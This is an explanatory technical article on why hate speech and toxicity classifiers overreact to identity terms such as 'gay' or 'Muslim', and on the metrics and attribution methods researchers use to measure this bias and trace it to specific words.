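# Bias in text classifiers: automatic misuse detection and end-to-end debiasing

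## How a classifier comes to treat a group's name as evidence of hate

A text classifier is a program that assigns labels to text. Email providers use classifiers to filter spam, and websites use them to find hateful or toxic comments. Perspective, a free toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, according to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025). Researchers call a classifier biased when it works better for texts about some groups of people than for texts about others. Much of their work concerns identity terms, words that name a social group, such as "Muslim", "gay" or "women". Many classifiers give a text a higher hate score merely because it contains one of these words.

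Developers train a modern classifier on texts that people have labelled, rather than writing rules for it. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive someone out of the discussion. During training, the classifier gives each text a score, typically between 0 and 1, and a formula called the loss measures how far that score is from the human label. Each training step slightly adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss. Because the loss depends only on how well the score matches the label, the classifier can learn any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not a person would accept it as a reason.

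Whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every text that scores above it. A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful text that it misses. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

### The fault in one sentence

Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) report in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as non-toxic. The sentences differ in one word and neither attacks anybody, so that word must account for the different ratings. Dixon and colleagues had already found that early classifiers trained on the Wikipedia comments gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

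Hate speech detectors still have this fault. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) ran nine detectors on texts about 34 identity groups written by language models. Eight of the nine did badly on texts about gay people. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about them and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, so about six in seven of its flags on these texts were mistakes. One harmless text that was flagged began "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight".

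Becker and colleagues attribute the many false positives about gay people to their own thresholds, which they had tuned for the best overall performance. The problem did not appear with the thresholds of the study they were replicating. But the thresholds explain only part of the problem, because a single threshold for all groups can produce more false positives about gay people only if harmless sentences about them already score higher than harmless sentences about others.

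### Whom each error harms

False positives affect group members who write about themselves and anyone discussing a subject in which the group's name naturally comes up. The harm depends on how the website uses the score. Dixon and colleagues point out that a site that deletes everything above a threshold makes it harder to talk about gay people. If moderators instead use the score to decide which comments to read first, and publish each one after reading it, comments containing "gay" appear sooner and other comments appear later.

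False negatives harm the people under attack, who lose the protection that other groups get. The people attacked may feel less safe on the platform or leave it.

Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found that the services both flagged harmless text and missed hate, often for the same groups. The services relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate. They flagged too much harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including counter-speech (replies that challenge hate) and slurs that a group has reclaimed. Google's text moderation service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were toxic, so at least 185 of the flagged texts were harmless. The texts came from ToxiGen, a collection that consists largely of machine-written hate without slurs. On the same collection,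 Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones.

A service whose classifier relies on names can be both too strict and too lenient about the same group. It removes friendly posts that contain the group's name and leaves up veiled attacks that avoid it.

A biased classifier can harm writers who don't name any group. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports substantial racial bias in every dataset it covers, and suggests that supposed signs of abuse may partly be signs of how members of a protected group talk. Classifiers can also miss hate against some groups more often than others. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four prompted language models and found that two still miss hateful statements about women more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups.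 The apparent gaps in false positives come mostly from reclaimed slurs.

### Where the link comes from

People who attack a group usually name it, so in a collection of real comments, the name is more common in abusive comments than in comments overall. Dixon and colleagues measured this for 51 identity terms. The table gives some of their figures, with the ratio of the two shares added in the last column.

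| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.9 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |

The ratio has a direct meaning. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic. If the same rate holds for the whole collection, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a comment containing "gay" is toxic:

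$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{gay}) = \frac{P(\text{gay} \mid \text{toxic}) \cdot P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{gay})} \approx \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

So a comment containing "gay" was more likely to be toxic than not, and a classifier with no other information would lower its loss by predicting toxicity. By the same calculation, about 6% of comments containing "heterosexual" were toxic, which is below the average for all comments. This fits the different treatment of gay and straight people in the example from Garg and colleagues.

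A neural network can in principle use context to learn that "gay" beside an insult means something different from "gay" beside "I am". But it learns the distinction only if ignoring it produces errors during training. When the training data contain few harmless sentences with the word, treating the word itself as evidence of hate causes almost no errors, so the network keeps doing it. Dixon and colleagues give this as the reason for the high scores, and their remedy was to add harmless examples.

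The way researchers gather data often makes the problem worse. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 tweets would contain only 10 to 300 abusive ones, and someone would still have to pay to label the rest. Many teams therefore search for keywords or topics that tend to attract abuse. This yields plenty of hateful posts, but it also makes the search topics much more strongly associated with hate in the dataset than in ordinary language. In one such dataset, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" occurred in abusive posts.

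The effect extends well beyond identity terms. Another dataset contained many sexist tweets about women as football commentators, and "football" and "sport" became two of its strongest predictors of abuse. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and tested it on 500 new tweets that mentioned either word. The classifier labelled 70% of them abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were. "Football" is a spurious cue in this dataset, meaning a feature that occurs with a label in the training data without being a reason for it.

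### The Gab Hate Corpus

A dataset can have this fault even if its posts were not collected by keyword search, as the widely used Gab Hate Corpus illustrates. Gab is a social network with a high rate of hate speech and a large far-right user base. *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* presents 27,665 posts from it, each labelled by at least three annotators for "hate-based rhetoric", meaning language that dehumanises a group or calls for violence against it. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* that the posts are a random sample from Gab, so the link between group names and hate in the data comes from the site's hostility rather than from a keyword search.

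Cai, Wunder and colleagues (2022), in *Power of Explanations*, train on 22,036 of these posts, of which 1,941 (8.8%) are labelled hateful. A program that labelled every post harmless would be right 91% of the time, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of performance on this corpus.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, found that 5,535 posts in the corpus, a fifth of the total, name at least one social group. They used the corpus's labelled posts to adapt BERT, a language model that has already learned general patterns of English, into a hate speech classifier. They did this 100 times, each time training on a random 80% of the posts and counting errors on the rest. For each identity term, they divided the number of false positives by the number of test posts containing the term. This ratio averaged 0.58, ranging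 from 0.03 for "Buddhist" to 1.00 for several terms, including "bisexual". The same ratio for false negatives averaged 0.12.

Some of that tilt occurs because most posts are harmless, and the only possible error on a harmless post is a false positive. The extreme values are also based on little data, because half of the terms appear in roughly forty posts or fewer. Even so, the spread between groups is very wide.

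Part of the bias may come from the labels themselves, and counting words would not reveal it. Eighteen trained research assistants made 91,967 judgements and often disagreed. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.23, although a version that allows for the rarity of hateful posts gives 0.67. The annotators disagreed more over posts naming groups that English text associates less with warmth and competence, and the classifiers also made more false positives and false negatives on such groups. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues interpret this as a sign that social stereotypes pass from annotators into classifiers. However, the evidence is a correlation, and for these annotators the team inferred the stereotypes from patterns of word use in Wikipedia without asking the annotators what they believed.

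### Right answers for wrong reasons

Kennedy and colleagues print two texts that a BERT classifier labelled as hate speech. One is a *New York Times* sentence saying that for many Africans "the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is black against black". The other is a Gab post that calls black people the most backward race in the world. Only the post is hate speech, but if the word "black" decided both labels, the correct label was no better justified than the incorrect one.

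Cai and colleagues call the newspaper case "wrong for wrong reasons" because the classifier made a wrong decision based on a word that does not justify it. A correct decision based on such a word is "right for wrong reasons". Both are cases of misuse, in which a classifier treats a word as evidence for a label that the word does not support. Decisions that are right for wrong reasons can raise a classifier's score. When Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 irrelevant topic words from the football dataset, the classifier's F1 score fell from 80.5 to 74.7. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of abusive posts caught.

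Slurs are fair evidence of abuse, and so is "nazi" when someone uses it to insult a stranger. But a classifier that gives "nazi" too much weight will also block a discussion of German history. Cai and colleagues count this over-sensitivity as misuse too, so they use the term "misuse detector" rather than "bias detector." No fixed list can divide the vocabulary into permitted and forbidden evidence, because a word may deserve some weight and still get too much.

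Comparing a wrong prediction with the human label reveals the error, but a prediction that is right by luck matches the label just as a sound one does. Cai and colleagues see no way to tell lucky predictions from sound ones without outside information, so they concentrate on the errors. In either case, it helps to know which words affected the score. Feature attribution estimates this by giving each word a number for how much it contributed to the classifier's prediction. The simplest method masks one word, runs the classifier again and records how far the score drops.

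### Why deleting the names is no cure

If words like "gay" and "Muslim" cause the bias, the obvious fix is to remove them from every text before classifying it. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" then become the same string, so the classifier must give them the same score.

In much hate speech, the group's name is the only evidence a classifier can use. Wiegand and colleagues quote a post whose author claims never to have had "an intelligent conversation with a woman". The post has no slur, threat or swear word, and without "woman" it would be a complaint about dull company. Because the attack depends partly on whom it names, a classifier without access to the name has to guess from the tone. When Kennedy and colleagues deleted group names from the Gab data, false positives on news articles fell, but the detection of hate speech got worse.

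Deleting a group's name also leaves behind spurious cues, the other words that often appear with it. In one of the datasets that Wiegand and colleagues examined, "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the best predictors of abuse, because antisemitic posts often repeated the claim that Jews control the media. In another, common Arabic first names also predicted abuse. Even with "Jew" and "Muslim" removed, a classifier can still learn to flag a harmless post about a film studio or a man called Nahid.

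## Measuring whether a classifier treats groups differently

Overall accuracy is almost useless for detecting whether a classifier overreacts to a group's name, because few texts name any one group. A classifier could misjudge every comment containing "gay" in the Wikipedia data of Dixon and colleagues and lose only half a percentage point of accuracy. Tests for bias therefore measure performance separately on texts about each group, or measure how the score changes when the group's name is changed.

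### Sentence templates and gaps in error rates

The easiest test uses made-up sentences. Dixon and colleagues wrote templates with a slot for an identity term, some harmless ("X people are just like everyone else") and some toxic ("I hate all X"). Filling the slots with about fifty terms gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. The template determines each sentence's label, so nobody has to label them by hand. Every term appears in the same templates, so if the classifier makes more mistakes with "gay" than with "straight", the word itself is responsible.

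To count the mistakes, the developer fixes a threshold and works out two rates for each term. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of toxic sentences that it misses. Dixon and colleagues then add up how far each term's rate lies from the rate for all sentences together. For false positives, with $T$ as the set of terms, they compute

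$$\text{False positive equality difference} = \sum_{t \in T} \left| \text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t \right|$$

and they do the same for false negatives. Suppose a test has three terms with equally many sentences, and the classifier flags 40% of the harmless sentences with "gay", 15% of those with "Muslim" and 5% of those with "straight". The overall rate is 20%, and the sum is 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.40.

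The sum is convenient for comparing two versions of one classifier, but it grows with the number of terms, so results from different word lists aren't comparable. It also doesn't show which group is worst off, so one still needs the separate rates. The sum depends on the threshold too. Dixon and colleagues used the one at which both error rates are equal on ordinary comments, and a website with a different threshold may have quite different gaps. They report a false positive total of 74.13 for their original classifier. Each difference is at most 1, so a single classifier can't score above 50 with fifty terms, and the figure probably adds up the ten copies of the classifier that they trained.

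A more serious problem is that the result depends on how the templates are worded. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, took five templates from a later version of this test set and wrote 43 variants that keep the meaning, for example by replacing "is" with "can be described as". A small group of experts voted on which variants to keep. The team then tested one classifier, trained on Wikipedia comments, on both the original and reworded templates. With the new wording, the false positive difference fell from 7.69 to 5.78 and the false negative difference rose from 1.22 to 2.77.

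One of the five templates also supplies about 72,000 of the 75,700 original sentences, so it nearly determines the totals. False positive differences for the individual original templates ranged from 1.96 to 19.2. Seshadri and colleagues warn that a developer choosing the "least biased" of several classifiers could pick a different one if the templates were worded slightly differently. They recommend handcrafted test sets where suitable ones exist, and otherwise a larger and more varied set of templates.

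Templates are still useful as a quick first check. If a classifier flags "I am gay", we can tell something is wrong without collecting a large set of comments. Passing the check is much weaker evidence that the classifier treats groups equally, because few people write sentences like those in the templates.

### Three scores for how well the classifier ranks texts

Many websites use the score itself, for instance to decide which comments moderators read first, so there may be no single threshold at which to count errors. In such cases, researchers often use AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that every such pair is in the right order, and random scores would give 0.5.

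Computing the AUC for each group separately can miss the bias entirely. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with invented comments about tall, average and short people. Their imaginary classifier scores all comments containing "short" too high, toxic or not. Within each group the AUC is 0.93, because toxic comments still mostly score above harmless ones about the same group. For all the comments together, the AUC drops to 0.79, because many harmless comments about short people outrank toxic comments about the other groups.

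Dixon and colleagues first tried to measure this with a "pinned" AUC, computed on a mix of a group's comments and a sample of all comments. Members of the same team later found that the result shifts with the proportion of toxic comments in each group. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) replaced it with three scores. In the paper, "subgroup" means texts that mention the group, "background" means all other texts, "positive" means toxic, and "negative" means harmless. BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative" and BNSP for "background negative, subgroup positive".

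| Score | Harmless texts used | Toxic texts used | Meaning of a low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | mention the group | mention the group | The classifier confuses toxic and harmless texts about the group |
| BPSN AUC | mention the group | do not mention it | Harmless texts about the group score too high, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC | do not mention the group | mention the group | Toxic texts about the group score too low, so false negatives are likely |

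Suppose a classifier gives scores of 0.6 and 0.3 to two harmless comments that name the group, and 0.5 and 0.9 to two toxic comments that don't. Matching each harmless comment with each toxic one makes four pairs. The toxic comment scores higher in three of them, so the BPSN AUC is 0.75. In the fourth, the harmless comment scores 0.6 and the toxic one 0.5, so any threshold low enough to catch the toxic comment also flags the harmless one.

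The example can be extended with two toxic comments that name the group, scored 0.7 and 0.8, and two harmless comments that don't, scored 0.1 and 0.2. Subgroup AUC is 1, because 0.7 and 0.8 both exceed 0.6 and 0.3. BNSP AUC is also 1. Only the BPSN score shows the fault, which is why Borkan and colleagues want all three reported for every group.

Borkan and colleagues tested the scores on seven simulated patterns of bias. A large upward shift in a group's scores reduced BPSN AUC to 0.76, and a large downward shift reduced BNSP AUC to 0.77. A small upward shift left all three AUCs at 0.99 or above, because one threshold could still separate toxic from harmless texts in both the group and the background. To detect such shifts, they add two "average equality gaps". The first is the probability that a toxic text about the group scores higher than a toxic text from the background, minus one half.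 The second is the same measure for harmless texts. Both should be 0, and the small shift raised them to 0.42.

A small shift in a group's scores causes no errors if the site picks a suitable threshold, but it matters when moderators work through a queue ranked by score, because it pushes harmless comments about the group up the queue. In another of the seven patterns, the group's scores were more spread out than everyone else's but had the same average, and neither the AUCs nor the gaps showed a problem. AUC also cannot reveal poor calibration within a group, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

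Data is the bigger obstacle, because these scores are most informative on real comments with reliable labels. Borkan and colleagues released 1.8 million comments labelled for toxicity. For 450,000 of them, paid raters also marked which groups the comment mentions, including through phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a search for identity terms would miss. In this collection, 28% of the comments about gay and lesbian people are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. AUC doesn't depend on the proportion of toxic comments, so it allows a comparison between groups whose toxicity rates differ.

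The team compared an early version of Perspective with a later one that Jigsaw had trained on extra harmless examples. Tests on real comments showed more bias than tests on templates, but the same groups fared worst in both. In comments of under 100 characters, the early version's scores for harmless and toxic comments about gay and lesbian people overlapped almost completely. The later version did better on these short comments but had changed much less on the full set. Because templates are all short, someone who tested only with them could easily have overestimated the improvement.

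### Swapping one group for another

In an identity swap, the developer takes a real comment that names a group, replaces the name with another group's, and compares the classifier's outputs on the two versions. This isolates the effect of the name, and no one needs to label the comment.

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, use the following measure of individual unfairness (IU):

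$$\text{IU}(x) = \left| f_{\hat{y}}(x) - \frac{1}{|G| - 1} \sum_{g' \neq g} f_{\hat{y}}\big(x^{(g')}\big) \right|$$

Here $x$ is a text about group $g$, $\hat{y}$ is the label the classifier gives it, and $f_{\hat{y}}(x)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to that label. $G$ is the set of groups, and $x^{(g')}$ is the same text with group $g'$ in place of $g$. The formula gives the absolute difference between the label's probability for the original text and its average probability for the swapped versions. Averaging this difference over many texts gives a score for the whole classifier.

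Suppose a classifier labels a comment about Muslims toxic with probability 0.80. Replacing "Muslims" with "Christians" lowers the probability to 0.40, and replacing it with "Jews" lowers it to 0.30. The average probability for the swapped versions is 0.35, so the individual unfairness is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45.

This formula averages the swapped scores before comparing them with the original, so differences in opposite directions can cancel out. If the original scores 0.60 and the two swapped versions score 0.90 and 0.30, their average is 0.60 and the unfairness is 0, although one swap would change the decision at a threshold of 0.5. Garg and colleagues avoid this in their counterfactual token fairness gap by taking the absolute value of each difference before averaging, which gives (0.30 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.30 here. With only two groups there is only one swap, so the two formulas agree.

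Garg and colleagues found an average gap of 0.140 for their original classifier on short harmless comments from an internet forum. On toxic comments the gap was 0.241, but the larger gap is much less clearly a fault. A good classifier should score "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differently, because only the first uses the identity word as an insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric, and they concentrate on harmless comments because they expect fewer asymmetric pairs there. Some remain, since a harmless comment that mentions "black power" may well become toxic when it mentions "white power" instead. Garg and colleagues also turned the gap into a training penalty, which they call counterfactual logit pairing.

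Some swaps also produce nonsense. Turning "Christians go to church" into a natural sentence about Jews requires changing "church" to "synagogue" as well as "Christians" to "Jews". Garg and colleagues therefore used only comments of at most ten words, where a single substitution is more likely to make sense. This makes the test cleaner but less like the material a website has to moderate.

### Swapping personal names

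A classifier can pick up associations with famous people, just as it can with groups. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, found that a toxicity classifier scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. Their method measures such differences in real, unlabelled comments. They drew 1,000 comments from each of four collections, from Facebook, Reddit and a fitness forum. Each comment contained a pronoun such as "he" or "she", which they replaced with the names of controversial public figures, one at a time.

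They summarise the results in four ways:

- **Score sensitivity** is the average change in score when a particular name replaces the pronoun.
- **Score deviation** is the standard deviation of a comment's scores across all the names, averaged over comments.
- **Score range** is the difference between a comment's highest and lowest score, averaged over comments.
- **Label distance** compares the comments that the classifier flags before and after a name goes in. It is 1 minus the number flagged both times divided by the number flagged at least once, averaged over names.

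If a classifier flags ten comments when they contain the pronoun and ten when they contain the name, and eight comments are flagged both times, then it has flagged twelve different comments and the label distance is 1 − 8/12, or about 0.33.

The average score range was only 0.10 to 0.12, but label distance ran from 0.10 to 0.40 depending on the threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues take this to mean that changing a name could reverse the label of roughly 10% to 40% of the comments flagged as toxic. Scores tended to change more for comments with low original scores than for those with high ones.

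Names sometimes carry meaning that a classifier should use. Prabhakaran and colleagues give the example of "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi". Patterns over many sentences are therefore more trustworthy than any single swap. The published experiment also concerns individuals rather than groups. Measuring bias against a nationality or religion would require lists of names typical of each, which the team suggests as future work.

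### HateCheck

HateCheck, a collection of 3,728 short English test cases, is meant to identify the kinds of sentence a classifier gets wrong, which none of these measures does. Each of its 29 functional tests covers one way of expressing hate or one kind of harmless text that resembles it. Its developers chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing people from civil society organisations. Some tests contain hate expressed through slurs, profanity or unusual spellings. Others contain counter-speech that quotes a hateful remark, or harmless words that look like slurs. A classifier that fails on counter-speech needs different training examples from one that fails on misspelt insults, and a single error rate wouldn't distinguish the two.

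HateCheck also allows a comparison between groups, since many of its cases come from templates that name women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. Total error rates are not a fair comparison, however, because a group could have more errors merely because its cases are harder. Wang and Song count 553 templates with a target group, of which only 421 exist in the same form for all seven. Most of the rest concern reclaimed slurs or words that resemble slurs, and these exist only for some groups. Wang and Song's 2026 audit of prompted language models therefore uses only the shared templates.

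Even then, only 96 of the shared templates are harmless, so one extra mistake raises a group's false positive rate by about one percentage point. The cases are also unambiguous by design, so failures clearly indicate a problem, but a pass is little evidence of how the classifier handles the borderline posts that human moderators argue over.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the design to ten languages, with 27 functional tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25. It omits reclaimed slurs and slur look-alikes because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. As a result, it cannot detect whether a classifier penalises a group's own speech by flagging reclaimed slurs, which is a well-known problem.

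HateCheck is more useful if the developer keeps it for testing instead of training on it. When Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained a classifier on it in *Checking HateCheck*, performance on ordinary hate speech data went down. What the classifier learned carried over mostly to similar HateCheck tests, which suggests that it had adapted to the style of the collection.

### News articles as a test of false positives

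To test whether a classifier applies associations learned from a hostile website to other texts, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained at least one of 25 words, with a balanced number of articles for each word. They assumed that the newspaper publishes hate speech only in quotations, so they counted every flagged article as a false positive without labeling the articles by hand. A BERT classifier trained on the Gab Hate Corpus got 77.8% of the articles right on average, so it flagged more than a fifth of them.

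A classifier that never flags anything scores 100% on this test, so Kennedy and colleagues also report F1 on held-out Gab posts. Deleting the 25 words, for example, raised accuracy on the articles to 89.8% but lowered F1 on Gab from 67.9 to 63.4.

The test's word list limits what it can find. The words were among the strongest predictors of hate in a simple word-counting classifier trained on Gab. They include "muslim", "jew", "homosexual", "democrat" and "religion", but not "straight" or "christian". The test is therefore good at measuring how strongly a classifier overreacts to words already associated with hate, but it doesn't compare these groups with groups that people rarely attack. Its single accuracy figure also doesn't show differences between the groups on the list. And because news articles are written very differently from forum posts, the error rate on articles can't be used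 to estimate the error rate on a social network.

### Why the measures disagree, and which to use

Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers and divided the bias measures into two families. Group measures compare a classifier's performance on different texts about different groups, while counterfactual measures, such as the identity swap, compare its results on versions of the same text. A classifier can do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other.

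On a forum where "gay" appears mostly in personal stories and "Muslim" mostly in arguments about foreign policy, a classifier might judge both kinds of text correctly, and so have equal error rates, but misjudge a personal story when "Muslim" is swapped into it. A group measure cannot detect this because the forum contains no such text. A classifier may also ignore both words, and so pass every swap test, but make more mistakes on text about Muslims because arguments about foreign policy are harder to judge.

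Group and counterfactual measures can also disagree because most of the group measures that Czarnowska and colleagues examined count decisions, whereas all the counterfactual ones use probabilities. A swap that moves a score from 0.70 to 0.90 increases a counterfactual measure but changes no decision at a threshold of 0.5.

Garg and colleagues observed the disagreement in practice. They replaced all identity terms with one placeholder, which reduced the swap gap to exactly 0. The average gap between groups in the share of harmless comments classified correctly fell from 0.084 to 0.039, but the same gap for toxic comments grew from 0.082 to 0.114.

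Wang and colleagues provide a later example, using BERT classifiers and the comments that Borkan and colleagues released. They compared ordinary training with training that adds copies of the texts with the groups swapped. In the table, each group gap is the sum of the distances between each group's error rate and the groups' average. For two groups, this equals the difference between their error rates. All figures are on a scale of 0 to 100, and lower is better.

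| Groups compared | Training | False positive gap | False negative gap | Average individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white | ordinary | 0.50 | 10.04 | 3.17 |
| Black, white | with swapped copies | 5.88 | 18.45 | 0.50 |
| Female, male | ordinary | 0.03 | 11.98 | 0.66 |
| Female, male | with swapped copies | 2.00 | 7.57 | 0.50 |
| Christian, Muslim, Jewish | ordinary | 5.77 | 30.90 | 1.27 |
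| Christian, Muslim, Jewish | with swapped copies | 5.67 | 24.12 | 0.90 |

The swap measure improved in all three comparisons, but for race both group gaps became much worse, and for gender they moved in opposite directions. Someone could therefore call the race classifier a success by reporting only individual unfairness, or a failure by reporting only error gaps.

To learn which users are affected by the classifier's mistakes on a particular website, the right measure is each group's error rates on labelled comments from that site, at the site's own threshold. The three AUC scores are more suitable if the classifier's scores will sort a queue or nobody has chosen a threshold yet. Swapping names in harmless texts is the better way to establish whether the name itself causes the difference, which a developer needs to know before trying to reduce the classifier's reliance on it.

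Evaluators also have to decide what to compare each group with. Czarnowska and colleagues distinguish comparing groups with one another, which shows whether any of them differ, from comparing each group with a background. The background can be all the texts, or only those about a privileged group if the concern is disadvantage. They suggest keeping the groups' results separate when it matters which groups are affected, because an average doesn't show which groups those are.

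Group measures are unreliable on small samples. Wang and colleagues used results on validation sets of 200 to 500 texts to try to predict which of several classifiers would be fairest on the test data. Individual unfairness predicted this well, but the group measures did no better than chance. This is unsurprising, since such sets contain few texts about each group. With 100 harmless comments about each of two groups and a true false positive rate of 10% for both, luck alone can produce a gap of about 8 percentage points. A developer would need roughly 300 harmless comments about each group to distinguish a real gap of 5 points from luck.

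## Finding the words a classifier relies on

Once a developer knows that group names change a classifier's scores, they need to find out which words to correct. Most repairs start from a debiasing list, a list of words whose influence the developer wants to reduce. A person can write this list from general knowledge, take it from word counts in the training data, or derive it by inspecting the trained classifier. These methods produce quite different lists, and only inspection shows how the classifier uses a word.

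### Lists from people and from word counts

People who write a list by hand usually start with the names of groups they expect others to attack. Such a list contains neutral words like "gay" and "Muslim", and the reason for including each word is obvious, but the list can leave out words that matter. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, trained a classifier on English tweets labelled for misogyny while reducing its reliance on 24 listed identity terms. They then repeated the training without "woman" and "women" on the list. On template sentences about women, average subgroup AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.69, slightly below the 0.71 of an uncorrected classifier. Results with this correction method varied a lot between training runs, so the exact size of the drop means little.

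A short list can still be good enough. Wang and colleagues cut a vocabulary of 222 words per gender down to five pronouns ("he", "his", "him", "she" and "her") and could detect and reduce gender bias about as well as before. This may have worked because pronouns are very common. It is hard to think of an equally small set for religions.

A simple statistical model can suggest words that nobody thought of. Kennedy and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the Gab posts, which gives each word $w$ one fixed weight $\beta_w$ and adds up the weights of the words in a post:

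$$s(x) = b + \sum_{w \in x} \beta_w$$

A large positive weight raises the hate score of every post that contains the word. The team got the 25 words for their news test by keeping the words near the top of this ranking that identify a group, so the list depends on both statistics and human judgement. It also depends on the dataset. When the team moved to Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, they used only the 10 of the 25 words that were also among the top predictors there.

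Word counts alone give a similar ranking. Zhang, Chen and Yang (2023), in *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective*, used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares a word's frequency in hateful texts with its frequency overall:

$$\text{PMI}(w, \text{hate}) = \log \frac{P(w \mid \text{hate})}{P(w)}$$

This score is the logarithm of the ratio in the earlier table of Wikipedia comments, where the ratio for "gay" was 6. Zhang and colleagues found more than 80 identity words with high scores across nine hate speech datasets. They also ran a program that recognises names to make sure that the words they kept were about identity.

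Without such a filter, insults can fill the top of the ranking. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found that the ten words with the highest PMI in Civil Comments, the collection that Borkan and colleagues released, were all insults. Insults predict toxicity better than group names do, so a ranking by strength of association tends to put them first, but the developer is looking for words that get more weight than they should.

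Word counts and linear weights also describe the training data rather than the classifier in use. A word that is common in hateful posts may have no effect on a BERT classifier's predictions, or may affect them only in certain sentences.

### Masking words: occlusion and SOC

Occlusion tests a trained classifier directly by masking one word and measuring how far the score drops. Zhang and colleagues applied it to four harmless Stormfront sentences that their classifier had labelled hateful, including "I wonder if one of these guys is a Jew". Masking the identity words changed the predicted probability by 0.76 on average, so these words probably caused most of the mistake.

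Occlusion can mislead when words change each other's meaning. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a review that contains "not interesting". Masking "interesting" makes the review less negative, so occlusion treats "interesting" as a negative word, although the negative meaning comes from the two words together. Similarly, if masking "Muslims" in an insult lowers the hate speech score, the classifier may be reacting to the name alone or, properly, to the name and the insult combined.

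Jin and colleagues therefore developed Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), which varies the neighbouring words and averages the result. For a word or phrase $p$ in a text $x$, the score is

$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}_\delta}\Big[ s(x_{-\delta};\, \hat{x}_\delta) - s(x_{-\delta} \setminus p;\, \hat{x}_\delta) \Big]$$

Here $x_{-\delta}$ is the text without the $N$ words on either side of $p$, and $\hat{x}_\delta$ is a set of replacements that a language model supplies for those words. $\setminus p$ means $p$ is masked, $s$ is the classifier's score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many sets of replacements. When Kennedy and colleagues applied SOC to hate speech, $s$ was the classifier's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate", both taken before conversion to probabilities.

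The harmless sentence "The Muslim bakery sells excellent bread" can serve as an example, with $N = 1$ and invented scores. The procedure first removes the neighbours of "Muslim", which are "The" and "bakery". The language model then proposes words for the two gaps that fit the rest of the sentence. The classifier scores each new sentence twice, once with "Muslim" and once with a blank in its place.

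| New neighbours | Score with "Muslim" | Score with "Muslim" masked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A … family" | 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| "One … shop" | 0.7 | −0.8 | 1.5 |
| "This … man" | 1.4 | −0.4 | 1.8 |

The SOC score of "Muslim" is the average difference, 1.6. With two labels, the raw score is the logarithm of the odds, so adding the word multiplies the odds of a "hate" label by about $e^{1.6} \approx 5$. Plain occlusion on the original sentence might have given only 0.7 if "bakery" offset part of the effect.

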